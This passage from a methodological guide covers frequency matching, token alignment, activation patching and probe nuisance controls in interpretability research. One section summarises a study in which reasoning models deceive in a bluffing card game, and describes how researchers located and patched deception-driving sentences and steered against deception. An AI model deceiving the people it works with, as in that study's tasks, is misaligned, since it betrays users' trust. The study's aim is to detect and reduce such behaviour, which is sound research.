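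The model itself provides a third estimate. For each token $w$, a researcher averages the probability that the model gives to it over many positions:

$$\alpha_w = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} p(w \mid x).$$

*Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* calculated this average from 8,192 Wikipedia passages. This requires the model's probabilities but not its training data, and it automatically uses the model's own tokenizer. However, the average partly reflects the topics of the passages, and the estimates for rare tokens will be too low if training leads the model to underestimate them, as Kar's analysis predicts.

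### A worked example

Researchers usually convert the counts to the Zipf scale, which is the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words:

$$Z_w = \log_{10}\left(10^9 \times \frac{n_w}{N}\right),$$

where $n_w$ is the word's count and $N$ is the number of words in the corpus. A word with a value of 3 occurs once in a million words, and a word with a value of 4 is ten times as common. The difference between two Zipf values is the difference in log frequency, $\Delta F$.

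The next step is to set a tolerance, the largest $\Delta F$ that a pair may have. If one unit of $\Delta F$ changes the measurement by $\beta$, a tolerance of $\delta$ limits the average bias from frequency to $|\beta|\,\delta$. With the invented value $\beta = -0.2$ from the formality example and a tolerance of 0.3, or a factor of two in frequency, the average bias is at most 0.06. The true $\beta$ is unknown, but a pilot study can estimate it roughly.

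Suppose the researcher wants to replace "love" in "I love my dog" with a verb of dislike. The Zipf-scale frequencies and token splits in the table are illustrative.

| Verb | Word frequency | Frequency of each token | $\Delta F$ from "love" | $\Delta F$ from "adore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 6.0 | 6.0 | | |
| adore | 3.9 | 6.4, 5.9 | | |
| hate | 5.3 | 5.3 | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| dislike | 4.2 | 4.2 | −1.8 | +0.3 |
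| despise | 3.7 | 5.0, 5.8 | −2.3 | −0.2 |
| loathe | 3.2 | 6.1, 4.4 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| abhor | 2.6 | 6.2, 4.8 | −3.4 | −1.3 |

No verb of dislike is within 0.3 of "love" in frequency, so the researcher could either accept "hate" and a larger difference or change the original sentence as well. "Adore" could be paired with "dislike" or "despise". "Despise" is the better match because it is about as strong as "adore" and also has two tokens, whereas "dislike" is weaker and has only one. The best pair is therefore "I adore my dog" and "I despise my dog".

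The first tokens of this pair still differ in frequency by 1.4, although the last tokens are almost equally common (5.9 and 5.8). If the researcher compares activations at the last token of the verb, the pair is well matched for the frequency of both the word and that token. Mean pooling also includes the first tokens, so their difference in frequency could affect the result.

When a language model writes the edits, a researcher can ask it for ten substitutes per word and let a program select the closest match. The program should do this before anyone looks at the activations, because otherwise the researcher may favour pairs that give the expected result.

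### Reporting what remains

Pairs within the tolerance can still be unbalanced as a group. If every substitute is 0.2 below the original, the bias with $\beta = -0.2$ is 0.04, however many pairs there are. The bias cancels if half the substitutes are 0.2 below and half are 0.2 above, provided frequency has the same effect in every pair. A selection program can bring the average difference close to zero by choosing a slightly more common substitute whenever the previous ones were too rare.

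A report should therefore state the averages of $\Delta F$ and $|\Delta F|$ for both words and tokens. Finding no statistically significant frequency difference between the two sides is not enough, because with 15 pairs even a large imbalance can fail to reach significance.

Researchers should also report how many pairs they discarded. If only 150 of 600 pairs have an acceptable match, the standard error of the average doubles. Discarding pairs also removes the words that are hardest to match. In the example, the study loses "love", "hate" and "abhor", so its result may not apply to the most common expressions of affection or the strongest expressions of dislike.

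### Comparing within frequency bands

Stratification discards fewer words. The researcher sorts texts into bands according to the frequency of the relevant word, compares texts with and without the concept inside each band, and averages the results:

$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_b \pi_b \left(\bar{y}_{b,1} - \bar{y}_{b,0}\right).$$

$\bar{y}_{b,1}$ and $\bar{y}_{b,0}$ are the average measurements in band $b$ with and without the concept, and $\pi_b$ is the band's share of all texts. This method particularly suits concept vectors because researchers often calculate them from unpaired texts.

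Stratification also shows whether the concept effect changes with frequency, which an overall average can't show. But frequencies still vary within a band. In the circuit study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, each band covered about 0.54 on the Zipf scale. If the words for the concept are mostly near the bottom of each band and the others near the top, part of the bias remains. Narrower bands reduce this bias, but some may contain words from only one side of the comparison, and those bands can't be used to estimate the concept effect.

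### Regression and its intercept

A regression can use all the pairs, including those with very different frequencies. The researcher fits

$$h'_i - h_i = a + b\,\Delta F_i + e_i,$$

where, as before, $h'_i$ belongs to the text with the concept. For a probe score, the terms are single numbers instead of vectors. The intercept $a$ is the predicted difference for a pair whose words are equally common. For a score with an average difference of $\bar{D}$, it is

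$$a = \bar{D} - b\,\overline{\Delta F}.$$

The intercept equals the concept effect, apart from random error, if frequency has a linear effect and no other difference between the two sides affects the measurement. If token count also differs, the regression needs a term for $\Delta K_i$. Even with that term, the intercept can be wrong in several ways.

**Little overlap.** If nearly all substitutes are rarer than the originals, the intercept describes a kind of pair that the data do not contain. Its standard error is

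$$\mathrm{SE}(a) = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{\overline{\Delta F}^{\,2}}{\sum_i (\Delta F_i - \overline{\Delta F})^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Take 100 pairs with $\sigma = 0.4$, and let $\Delta F$ have an average of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the intercept is then 0.126, compared with 0.04 for a plain average of 100 pairs. The regression has kept all the pairs, but they are only as informative about the concept as ten perfectly matched ones.

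**Nonlinearity.** The standard error is valid only if the relationship is linear. Suppose the concept has no effect and frequency changes the score by $0.1\,(\Delta F)^2$. Pairs with $\Delta F = -1$ then have a difference of 0.1, and pairs with $\Delta F = -2$ have a difference of 0.4. A straight line through these points has an intercept of −0.2, so the researcher would report a concept effect that does not exist. A curve might fit better, but without pairs near zero, the researcher cannot tell which curve is right.

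**Noisy counts.** Random errors in $\Delta F$ make the estimated slope too small. If $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in the measured $\Delta F$ that reflects real differences, the average slope in large samples is $\lambda\beta$, and the intercept is

$$a = \tau + (1 - \lambda)\,\beta\,\overline{\Delta F}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, a fifth of the frequency bias remains. In the formality example, where frequency contributes 0.30, the remaining bias is 0.06. More accurate frequency counts would reduce it, but adding more pairs would not.

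Noisy counts also affect matching. Suppose the formal words in a study have an average Zipf value of 3 and the plain words an average of 5, with normally distributed values and $\lambda = 0.8$ within each group. If a formal word and a plain word both have a measured value of 4, their expected true values are 3.8 and 4.2, a difference of 0.4. This is because error has probably raised the formal word's count and lowered the plain word's.

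### Matched stimuli or regression?

People recognize common words faster than rare ones, so psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long faced the same choice. They can compare small sets of words matched for frequency, length and other properties, or measure responses to a large, varied set of words and adjust for these properties statistically.

Matching does not require the researcher to know the shape of the frequency effect, and readers can inspect the matched words. Critics object that each additional property shrinks the pool of usable words, until those left are no longer typical of the language. Sorting words into "rare" and "common" also discards information about words of intermediate frequency. Controlling for these properties with regression instead keeps the natural variety of words, but the result depends on the regression model and on how accurately the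 properties were measured.

Large word sets are much easier to use in research on activations, since running a model on another thousand sentences takes little time. This favours regression, but a larger set does not create overlap in frequency where the vocabulary has none. It often works best to match the pairs within a generous tolerance and then use regression to adjust for the small differences that remain. If the average $\Delta F$ is −0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.2, the standard error of the intercept in the example above falls from 0.126 to 0.041. The shape of the frequency effect also matters much less, because $\Delta F$ is close to zero for all the pairs.

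### An adjustment across 81 languages

Wang, Qin and Liu show how hard it can be to interpret such an adjustment in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (2026). They compared the words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages, using the final-layer activations of two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large. For each language, they calculated how similar the concepts were to one another, then measured how much these similarities differed between languages. Concepts they class as sociocultural, such as colours, numbers and tools, had more consistent relations across languages than concepts of nature and motion. The gap in dissimilarity was 0.050 in mBERT and 0.055 in XLM-R-large.

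A second analysis included word frequency, which had a negative coefficient in both models (−0.026 and −0.014), so concepts with more common words tended to have more similar activations across languages. In this analysis, the gap between the two groups of concepts, calculated from the published coefficients, is −0.001 in mBERT and 0.032 in XLM-R-large. These figures alone do not show that frequency explains the whole gap in mBERT and less than half of it in XLM-R-large.

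That conclusion would be wrong because the two analyses measured different outcomes. The first compared the relations between concepts, and the second measured how similar the activations for a single concept were in two languages. These figures don't show how much of the change is due to frequency. To find out, the researchers would have to run the same analysis with and without adjusting for frequency. They also used English word frequencies for all 81 languages. A word can be common in English and rare in Thai, so these counts are noisy and the adjustment may be incomplete.

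Wang and colleagues state that their adjusted models do not show that their main contrast is independent of word frequency or unchanged by adjustment.

### Why surprisal needs its own control

Matching words for frequency does not balance their surprisal, which also depends on context. In the rewritten news articles that Cekini and colleagues studied, for example, average word frequency and average surprisal both fell, even though rarer words tend to have higher surprisal.

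The model under study can calculate surprisal directly. For a word with $k$ tokens, it is the sum over the tokens:

$$S = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log_2 p(t_j \mid \text{preceding tokens}).$$

Infini-gram can also estimate a word's probability in context by dividing corpus counts. For example, the count of "natural language processing" divided by the count of "natural language" gives the probability that "processing" comes next. This works only for short contexts, because most longer sequences never occur in the corpus.

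Matching words for both frequency and surprisal leaves few candidates, but the researcher can change a word's surprisal, unlike its frequency, by changing the context. "Adore" is probably less surprising than "despise" after "As for my dog, I", but more surprising after "As for traffic jams, I". If the researcher uses both verbs in both contexts, the differences in surprisal have opposite signs and can largely cancel out. The topic has to come before the verb, because later words cannot change the verb's surprisal.

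The researcher should also check the words after the verb, since their surprisal can change too. These values depend on the model, so a pair with balanced surprisal in one model may be unbalanced in another.

### When rarity belongs to the concept

The main objection to matching is that some concepts, such as formality, inherently involve rare words. A researcher who compares only equally common words removes part of what makes a text formal or technical.

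Whether this is a mistake depends on where the frequency difference comes from. If it comes from the editor's habits, matching removes only bias. If it comes from the vocabulary of the concept, frequency is one of the ways in which the concept affects the activations. If $v$ is again the part of the frequency difference that comes from the concept's vocabulary, and token count stays fixed, the full effect of making a text formal in the linear model is

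$$\tau + \beta v,$$

while a matched comparison estimates only $\tau$. The first quantity describes what happens when people write formally in the usual way. The second describes what formality contributes among equally common words.

In the formality example, $\tau$ is zero and frequency contributes 0.30. The probe would therefore respond in the same way to rare slang as to rare formal words, which counts against saying that it detects formality, even if rarity is part of formality. Adding rare informal words to the study would test this directly. If the score is higher for rare formal words than for equally rare slang, the model represents something about formality beyond rarity.

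Matching also changes which formal words the study includes. It keeps those that are as common as plain words, perhaps "require" and "purchase", which are among the least distinctive examples of formal language. A concept vector built from these words may not apply well to texts with "remuneration" or "endeavour".

Slang and technical terms are hard to match because their frequency depends on the source. A slang word can be common on social media and rare in books. Speer's procedure drops the source with the highest frequency for each word, so a word that is common only on Twitter looks rare in the combined list. A researcher using this list might match that word with one that is rare everywhere, although the model may have seen the slang word far more often.

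If rarity could be part of the concept, a researcher can report estimates with and without the contribution of frequency. If both come from one regression on the same pairs, the average difference $\bar{D}$ includes that contribution, the intercept $a$ excludes it, and the gap between them is $b\,\overline{\Delta F}$. With matching, the two estimates come from different words, so the gap can also reflect the change in words. If every technical term in a study is rarer than every everyday word, neither method can separate technicality from rarity. The researcher then needs other words, such as technical terms that have become common and everyday words that have fallen out of use.

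## How can texts with different token counts be compared?

Words matched for frequency can still have different token counts. If a tokenizer splits "abominate" into " ab", "omin" and "ate", the original text "I love my dog" has four tokens and the edited text "I abominate my dog" has six. The table lists the tokens that each method compares and their positions in the two texts.

| Method | Tokens compared |
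|---|---|
| Equal token counts only | none, because the researcher discards the pair |
| Same position | I–I (1–1), love–ab (2–2), my–omin (3–3), dog–ate (4–4) |
| Same role | love–ate (2–4), my–my (3–5), dog–dog (4–6) |
| Longer original, "I do so love my dog" | do–ab (2–2), so–omin (3–3), love–ate (4–4), my–my (5–5), dog–dog (6–6) |
| Averages within spans | love–average of ab, omin and ate (2 with 2 to 4), my–my (3–5), dog–dog (4–6) |

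### Keeping only pairs with equal token counts

The strictest method is to keep a pair of texts only if the tokenizer of the model under study splits both complete texts into the same number of tokens. Allowing only single-token words makes this filter stricter.

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, match token counts in prompts that ask a vision-language model for the value of one bar in a chart. The prompt identifies the bar by two names, and each replacement name must have as many tokens as the original and occupy the same positions. This rule is easy to follow because the names are meaningless pseudowords, so any other pseudoword that meets these conditions can replace them.

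The rule is more restrictive when the words have to express a concept. The frequency-matching example had two verbs of affection ("love" and "adore") and five of dislike, giving ten possible pairs. "Love", "hate" and "dislike" were single tokens, and the other four verbs had two tokens each. The table shows the effect of applying both filters to these illustrative figures.

| Filter | Pairs kept | Mean frequency of the dislike verbs (Zipf) | Mean $\Delta F$ |
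|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3.80 | −1.15 |
| Equal token counts | 5 | 3.80 | −0.94 |
| Single tokens only | 2 | 4.75 | −1.25 |

The dislike verbs that pass the single-token filter are on average about nine times as common as the full set. The filter removes "despise", "loathe" and "abhor", so the study would test ordinary dislike and provide little evidence about revulsion. Tokenizers merge frequent strings first, so requiring a single token works roughly like setting a minimum frequency. A minimum doesn't make the two sides equal, and here the frequency difference between affection and dislike is slightly larger after filtering than before.

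The filter can also remove more examples from one group than from another. Judging by Wolfe and Caliskan's counts for first names, a single-token filter for BERT would keep most white male names but few Black female names.

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) list the equal-length requirement among the limitations of their method and note that differences between tokenizers make it harder to meet. They edited questions by hand to change the right answer. In "What kind of parents make the happiest child?", they replaced "parents" with "action", which makes the question ungrammatical. The paper doesn't explain this choice, but requiring equal length makes such compromises more likely because it rules out replacement words without regard to grammar or meaning.

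Two texts that pass the filter can still have tokens with different functions at the same position. Suppose a tokenizer splits "can't stand" into " can", "'t" and " stand". "I can't stand my dog" then has six tokens, just like "I abominate my dog", and "my" and "dog" line up. But position 2 pairs a complete auxiliary verb with the beginning of "abominate", and position 3 pairs a negation with a fragment from the middle of that word. The model has not processed the whole expression in either text until position 4.

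Two texts can also have the same total token count when their edited expressions differ in length, for example if the verb is one token longer and the noun one token shorter. The filter should therefore compare counts for each edited expression separately, as Niu and colleagues do when they change both names in a prompt.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Equal length matters most in activation patching, which tests whether an activation affects the model's output. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on a second prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how the output changes. In Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the replacement at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is

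$$h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x').$$

The same $t$ appears on both sides, so the formula assumes that position $t$ has the same function in both texts.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend creating the second prompt by symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones and keeps the sequence length equal. Their measure of success is the logit difference $LD$, the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus that of the altered prompt's answer. They scale the effect of a patch as

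$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{altered}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{altered}}},$$

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour.

If a researcher ignores the different lengths of the "love" and "abominate" sentences, a patch at position 3 replaces "my" with "omin", and a patch at position 4 replaces "dog" with "ate". In layers near the output, the second patch makes the model predict what follows "I abominate", perhaps "my", instead of what follows "I love my dog". This changes the output a great deal, but the change has little to do with the difference in meaning between "love" and "abominate".

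A misaligned patch can even look like a success. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference, because the model loses its confidence in the wrong answer. Suppose the logit difference is 2 for the clean prompt and −2 for the altered one. A patch that leaves the model with no preference between the two answers brings it to 0, and the formula gives

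$$\frac{0 - (-2)}{2 - (-2)} = 0.5.$$

The researcher would report that the patch restored half of the behaviour, even though the patch only destroyed information. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the scores of the individual answers. In this example, the clean answer's probability might barely have risen.

They also stress that patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. For the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", changing the names shows where the model represents names. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, so patching traces both the name that should come next and that name's position. They don't discuss unequal token counts, but by the same reasoning, if an edit moves every later word, patching will also trace position.

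When researchers can't find a replacement of equal length, they can add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, which leaves the token count unchanged. Zhang and Nanda accept this as a fallback, but found that it can give different results from token replacement. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching feed-forward layers was two to five times higher with noise.

They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation, and give tentative evidence from GPT-2 small. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, certain attention heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 26% on the correct name and 21% on the other name. Restoring the output of an earlier group of heads recovered the full effect after token replacement (1.04 on the scale above) but only about half after noise (0.49).

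Noise has a further drawback for comparing concepts, because it can show that "love" matters to the output, but the noisy prompt has no expression of revulsion to compare it with.

### Matching positions by role

A researcher can keep pairs of unequal length by matching tokens according to their role in the sentence. The patching formula then needs a map $\pi$ from positions in one text to positions in the other:

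$$h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,\pi(t)}(x').$$

For the "love" and "abominate" sentences, $\pi(2) = 4$, $\pi(3) = 5$ and $\pi(4) = 6$. To build the map, the researcher finds the token that contains the last character of the edited word and matches the remaining tokens by counting from the end of each text. A program should confirm that these later tokens are identical, because an edit at the end of a word can change how the tokenizer splits the characters next to it.

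One method compares activations at the **last token of the edited word**, here "love" with "ate". This assumes that the model has assembled the whole word at its last token. Kaplan and colleagues' results for Llama 2 support this assumption, but only after the layers that merge the tokens, so the comparison should start after those layers. The method fails for words that the model never merges well.

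The researcher can compare activations at the first shared token after the edit, which here is "my" in both texts. Both tokens have the same embedding, so any difference between their activations must come from their positions or from what attention has brought in from earlier words. This removes the edited token's identity from the comparison, but little information about the verb may reach "my", which would make a real concept effect look small.

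**End of the text.** Comparing "dog" with "dog" has the same advantage and gives the model more opportunity to use the verb. It also lets other differences build up further, including any change in how surprising "dog" is. If the edited word ends the text, this comparison is the same as the first one.

None of these choices removes a difference in word frequency. "Love" is far more common than "abominate" wherever the researcher reads the activation. Comparing activations at a shared word, such as "my", doesn't help either, because attention copies information from the verb, and in BERT rare words contribute longer vectors. Alignment only determines which activations the researcher compares, so the words also need to be matched for frequency.

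Patching by role has another problem, because two of the three pieces have no counterpart. If the researcher copies "ate" into the position of "love", the patched text contains no " ab" or "omin". If the researcher instead copies "love" into the position of "ate", the model can still attend from "my" and "dog" to the two earlier pieces. Together, those pieces already suggest "abominate", "abominable" or "abomination", which all express revulsion.

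The two directions can therefore give different results even if the last piece matters equally in both. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related asymmetry in circuits where either of two components is enough to produce the output. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring one restores the output. If "omin" and "ate" both signal revulsion, replacing only "ate" could make "ate" look unimportant.

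Replacing all three pieces avoids this, but a larger patch also overwrites more of the model's state. Niu and colleagues faced the same issue with images. They changed a bar's height by one step and patched either the region around its top, where the images differed, or the unchanged part of the bar. In one of their two models, patching the changed region restored 78% of the original preference between answers, compared with 33% for the unchanged part. The gap remained when the changed region had no more tokens than the unchanged part, so patch size can't explain it. A study of split words could likewise compare the three-token patch with a patch of three tokens elsewhere in the sentence.

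### Lengthening the shorter text

The researcher can also add words to the shorter text until the positions line up. "I do so love my dog" has six tokens, and "love", "my" and "dog" are at the same positions as "ate", "my" and "dog" in the edited text. This removes the difference in absolute position and gives the last word the same number of earlier tokens to attend to in both texts.

Adding "do so" makes the affection more emphatic and slightly old-fashioned, so the comparison is now between emphatic love and revulsion. The researcher could instead put the extra tokens at the start, as in "Well, I love my dog". This doesn't modify the verb, but "love" then directly follows "I", while " ab" and "omin" come between "I" and "ate".

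Lengthening a text is different from the padding that software adds when it processes several texts at once. The software usually fills out shorter texts with special tokens and masks these tokens so that they don't affect the others. If it also corrects the position numbers, padding on the left aligns the ends of the texts in memory without changing their activations.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, lengthen texts to patch whole sentences. They gave four reasoning models tasks in which deception is advantageous, such as a card game with bluffing. For selected sentences in a model's written reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and looked for points where one sentence raised the rate of deception by more than 30 percentage points. They then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads throughout that sentence with those from an honest continuation of the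 same text.

When the honest sentence had fewer tokens than the deceptive one, more honest sentences were added until there were enough tokens. Activations were patched by position, from the first honest token into the first position of the deceptive sentence, from the second into the second, and so on. If the deceptive sentence had 20 tokens and the honest one had 14, the last six positions would receive activations from the next honest sentence.

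In the card game, where Merrill and Srivastava had selected the heads, the patch lowered the typical probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens by 45.5% to 75.4%, depending on the model. Patching randomly chosen heads usually lowered it by less than 15%. Part of the drop could still come from inserting unrelated words, which would make any specific sentence less likely. To check this, they also inserted activations from deceptive sentences in other texts, which had a smaller effect in every model. This supports their claim that the honest content matters, but each of these replacements was an average over ten sentences, which may disturb the model differently from the activations of one real sentence.

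The procedure suits freely written sentences, whose words don't correspond one to one anyway. It would work poorly for a minimal edit. To match the three tokens of "abominate", the researcher would extend "love" to "love my dog", then patch "my" into "omin" and "dog" into "ate". The spans would have equal length, but their tokens would be as misaligned as in the naive comparison by position.

### Length-matched filler as a control

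The lengthened original can also serve as a control for the extra tokens. Let $h_{\text{love}}$, $h_{\text{filler}}$ and $h_{\text{abom}}$ be the activations at "dog" in "I love my dog", "I do so love my dog" and "I abominate my dog". The filler's effect is $h_{\text{filler}} - h_{\text{love}}$. Subtracting it from the effect of the edit gives

$$(h_{\text{abom}} - h_{\text{love}}) - (h_{\text{filler}} - h_{\text{love}}) = h_{\text{abom}} - h_{\text{filler}}.$$

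The original cancels out, leaving a comparison between two texts of equal length. The first difference is still worth reporting because it shows how much two extra tokens can change the activation while the verb stays the same. Every filler has some meaning, so it is better to average over several, such as "do so", "will always" and "can only". Most fillers consist of common words, so they don't control for the rarity of "abominate".

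*What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, 2026) uses filler to test how language models respond to changes in the passages supplied with a question. Du took questions a model had answered wrongly and either added missing evidence or deleted irrelevant passages. Adding evidence lengthened the prompt by about 57 tokens on average, and deleting passages shortened it by about 451, so the change in length alone could have improved the answers.

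As controls, Du added irrelevant passages instead of the missing evidence, or, instead of deleting irrelevant passages, replaced them with other material of the same length at the same positions. The matched prompts differed by less than 0.2 tokens on average. Adding the missing evidence corrected 22.3 percentage points more of the wrong answers than adding irrelevant passages, and deleting irrelevant passages corrected 10.1 points more than replacing them.

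In a separate sample without these controls, adding evidence corrected 32.8% of the answers and deletion corrected 13.6%. The drop from 32.8% to 22.3% doesn't measure the effect of length, because the two samples contain different questions. The experiment measures answers, not activations, so it shows how to build such a control but not how much extra tokens change activations.

### Averaging within spans

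The loosest method doesn't match individual tokens. The researcher divides both texts into corresponding spans, averages the activations in each span, and compares the averages:

$$\bar{h}_s = \frac{1}{|P_s|} \sum_{p \in P_s} h_p,$$

where $P_s$ is the set of positions in span $s$. Here the spans are "I", the verb, "my" and "dog". For a single vector per text, the researcher averages the four span vectors with equal weights. The verb then has a weight of one quarter in both texts, whereas in ordinary mean pooling its weight would rise from one quarter to one half.

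This corrects the weights, but the result still depends on what the pieces contain. Suppose "love" scores 3 along some direction and each shared token scores 1, so the original text averages 1.50. If the substitute has the same meaning, a good method should also return 1.50.

| Scores of the three pieces | Average over all tokens | Average over spans | Only the last piece for the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
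| 3, 3, 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.50 |

Averaging within spans removes the whole error if every piece carries the full meaning. But if only the last piece does, the early pieces dilute it, and the result is further from 1.50 than with ordinary pooling. Averaging also tends to shorten the vector of a split word, as Zhou and colleagues found for country names, so token count would again affect a comparison of distances or lengths.

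For long spans with no clear alignment, averaging may be the only practical choice. Merrill and Srivastava averaged the head outputs over each honest and each deceptive sentence and used the mean difference as a steering direction. Adding this direction while one of the models wrote its next 50 tokens reduced the rate of deception from 63.0% to 51.9%. The direction therefore has some effect on deception, but it could also reflect sentence length if one kind of sentence tends to be longer.

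### Scoring answers with several tokens

Token counts can also differ in the output. Suppose a researcher patches an activation and checks whether "love" or "abominate" is then more likely as the next word. The probability of "love" is 0.20, and the probability of " ab" is 0.10. Given the tokens before them, "omin" and "ate" each have a probability of 0.90.

The probability of the first token alone overstates the probability of "abominate" because it includes every word that begins with " ab". The probability of the whole word is the product $0.10 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 = 0.081$. Niu and colleagues score an answer $a$ by its log probability, $S(a)$, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. This is the negative of the answer's surprisal.

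Longer answers tend to have lower log-probability sums, so some researchers divide by the number of tokens. This can reverse the ranking. The geometric mean for "abominate" is 0.43 per token, more than twice the probability of "love", only because its last two tokens are easy to predict from the first.

Niu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing changes. They calculate the margin between the two answers, $M = S(a_o) - S(a_c)$, where $a_o$ is the original answer and $a_c$ the counterfactual one. They do this for the original input ($M_o$), the counterfactual input ($M_c$) and the patched run ($M_p$), and report

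$$R = \frac{M_p - M_c}{M_o - M_c}.$$

If the longer answer's score is lower by the same amount in all three runs, that amount cancels in both differences.

Dividing by length does less harm when a researcher scores the same text with and without a patch, as Merrill and Srivastava do with their deceptive sentences, because both runs have the same number of tokens. But it affects comparisons of patch effects between answers of different lengths. If a patch raises the log probability of " ab" by 1.2 and leaves the other two tokens unchanged, the sum rises by 1.2 but the average by only 0.4. With the same patch effect on a one-token answer, both would rise by 1.2.

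Yeo and colleagues average patch effects over all output tokens, but they use cosine similarity to compare only the pattern of effects across positions and layers. Dividing every effect by the same number of tokens doesn't change that pattern.

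## Which controls separate a concept effect from the effect of editing?

Frequency matching and token alignment only address differences the researcher has already identified, and rarely remove those differences completely. If the activations for "I adore my dog" and "I despise my dog" still differ, part of the difference may come from changing any word at all. To estimate that part, the researcher can measure the effect of edits that leave the concept unchanged, or remove a suspected cause and measure the difference that remains.

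### Why accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. As in the earlier example of a probe that also detects rarity, the scores $T$ and $T + \alpha N$ both have a perfect AUROC if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Here $T$ is 1 for texts with the concept and $N$ is 1 for texts with the nuisance. Only the second score changes when an edit changes the nuisance alone, so Klein uses such edits to measure nuisance sensitivity:

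$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in } s \text{ when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{average } s \text{ for } T = 1 \;-\; \text{average } s \text{ for } T = 0}.$$

The measure is positive if the score moves towards the class in which the nuisance was more common during training. For $T + \alpha N$, the numerator is $\alpha$ and the denominator is 1, because the denominator comes from texts in which concept and nuisance are unrelated. The measure therefore equals $\alpha$. If concept and nuisance agreed in 90% of the texts, the denominator would be $1 + 0.8\alpha$, and a true sensitivity of 0.40 would appear as 0.30.

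### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein tested probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using mean-pooled activations from seven layers of each. For each model and dataset, Klein trained 70 probes using three ordinary methods with various settings. In the main condition, concept and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts.

The table shows the four settings and the range of $\mathrm{CF}_N$ among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the most accurate probe, within a margin of 0.01.

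| Texts | Concept | Nuisance | Edits kept | $\mathrm{CF}_N$, Qwen | $\mathrm{CF}_N$, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | opinion of service | opinion of food | 86 of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | surgeon or nurse | gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Product reviews | negative opinion | first-person wording | 736 of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
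| Product reviews | negative opinion | negation | 834 of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

People wrote the edits to the restaurant reviews, and the language model gpt-oss-120b wrote the other edits. Two language models then judged every pair, and Klein kept only the pairs that both accepted.

In the biographies, 65 of the 70 ordinary probes for Qwen were equivalent to the best one. Changing the subject's gender moved these probes' occupation scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, moved scores by a median of 1% to 6% of the class gap across the settings. The comparison is not biased in favour of a gender effect, because the placebo figures average absolute changes, while the gender figures let opposite changes cancel.

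Accuracy also doesn't reliably predict which probe is less sensitive. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and $\mathrm{CF}_N$ ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across models and settings. Testing the probes with edits to the concept itself didn't identify the less sensitive ones either. In the restaurant reviews, every probe close to the best responded strongly when the opinion of the service changed (0.84 to 1.19), but their sensitivity to the opinion of the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

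In the two sets of product reviews, the probes' median sensitivity was higher for first-person wording (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06). First-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), whereas negation is much more common in negative ones (64% and 30%), so the sensitivity doesn't seem to come from natural associations. A nuisance can therefore affect a probe without any natural connection to the concept. If an editor model happens to use rarer words on one side of the training pairs, a probe could learn rarity in the same way.

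However, Klein did not test word frequency or token count as nuisances. The placebos don't control for either one because they were not designed to change it by a set amount. They were also smaller than the edits to the restaurant reviews, so they underestimate how much an edit as large as those would move the scores.

Frequency and token count may have contributed to the gender result. The gender edits changed first names as well as pronouns, and Wolfe and Caliskan found that female names in the United States tend to be rarer and more likely to split into several tokens. Editing in both directions doesn't cancel this difference, because $\mathrm{CF}_N$ counts female-to-male and male-to-female changes with opposite signs.

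### Balanced training and nuisance erasure

A researcher can prevent much of this problem by training the probe on balanced data, in which the nuisance is equally common with and without the concept. Erasure is an alternative for data that are not balanced. For each class $t$, Klein calculated the average activation difference associated with the nuisance,

$$d_t = \text{mean}(h \mid T = t, N = 1) - \text{mean}(h \mid T = t, N = 0),$$

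and removed the components of every activation along these two directions before training the probe. Holding $T$ fixed keeps the concept's own effect out of $d_t$.

The next table compares $\mathrm{CF}_N$ for logistic-regression probes. Each cell gives Qwen's value, then Gemma's. Klein chose each probe's layer and settings by accuracy on separate data.

| Nuisance | Correlated data | Correlated data with erasure | Balanced data |
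|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of food | 0.83, 0.63 | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.13, 0.00 |
| Gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.00, −0.01 |
| First-person wording | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.00 |
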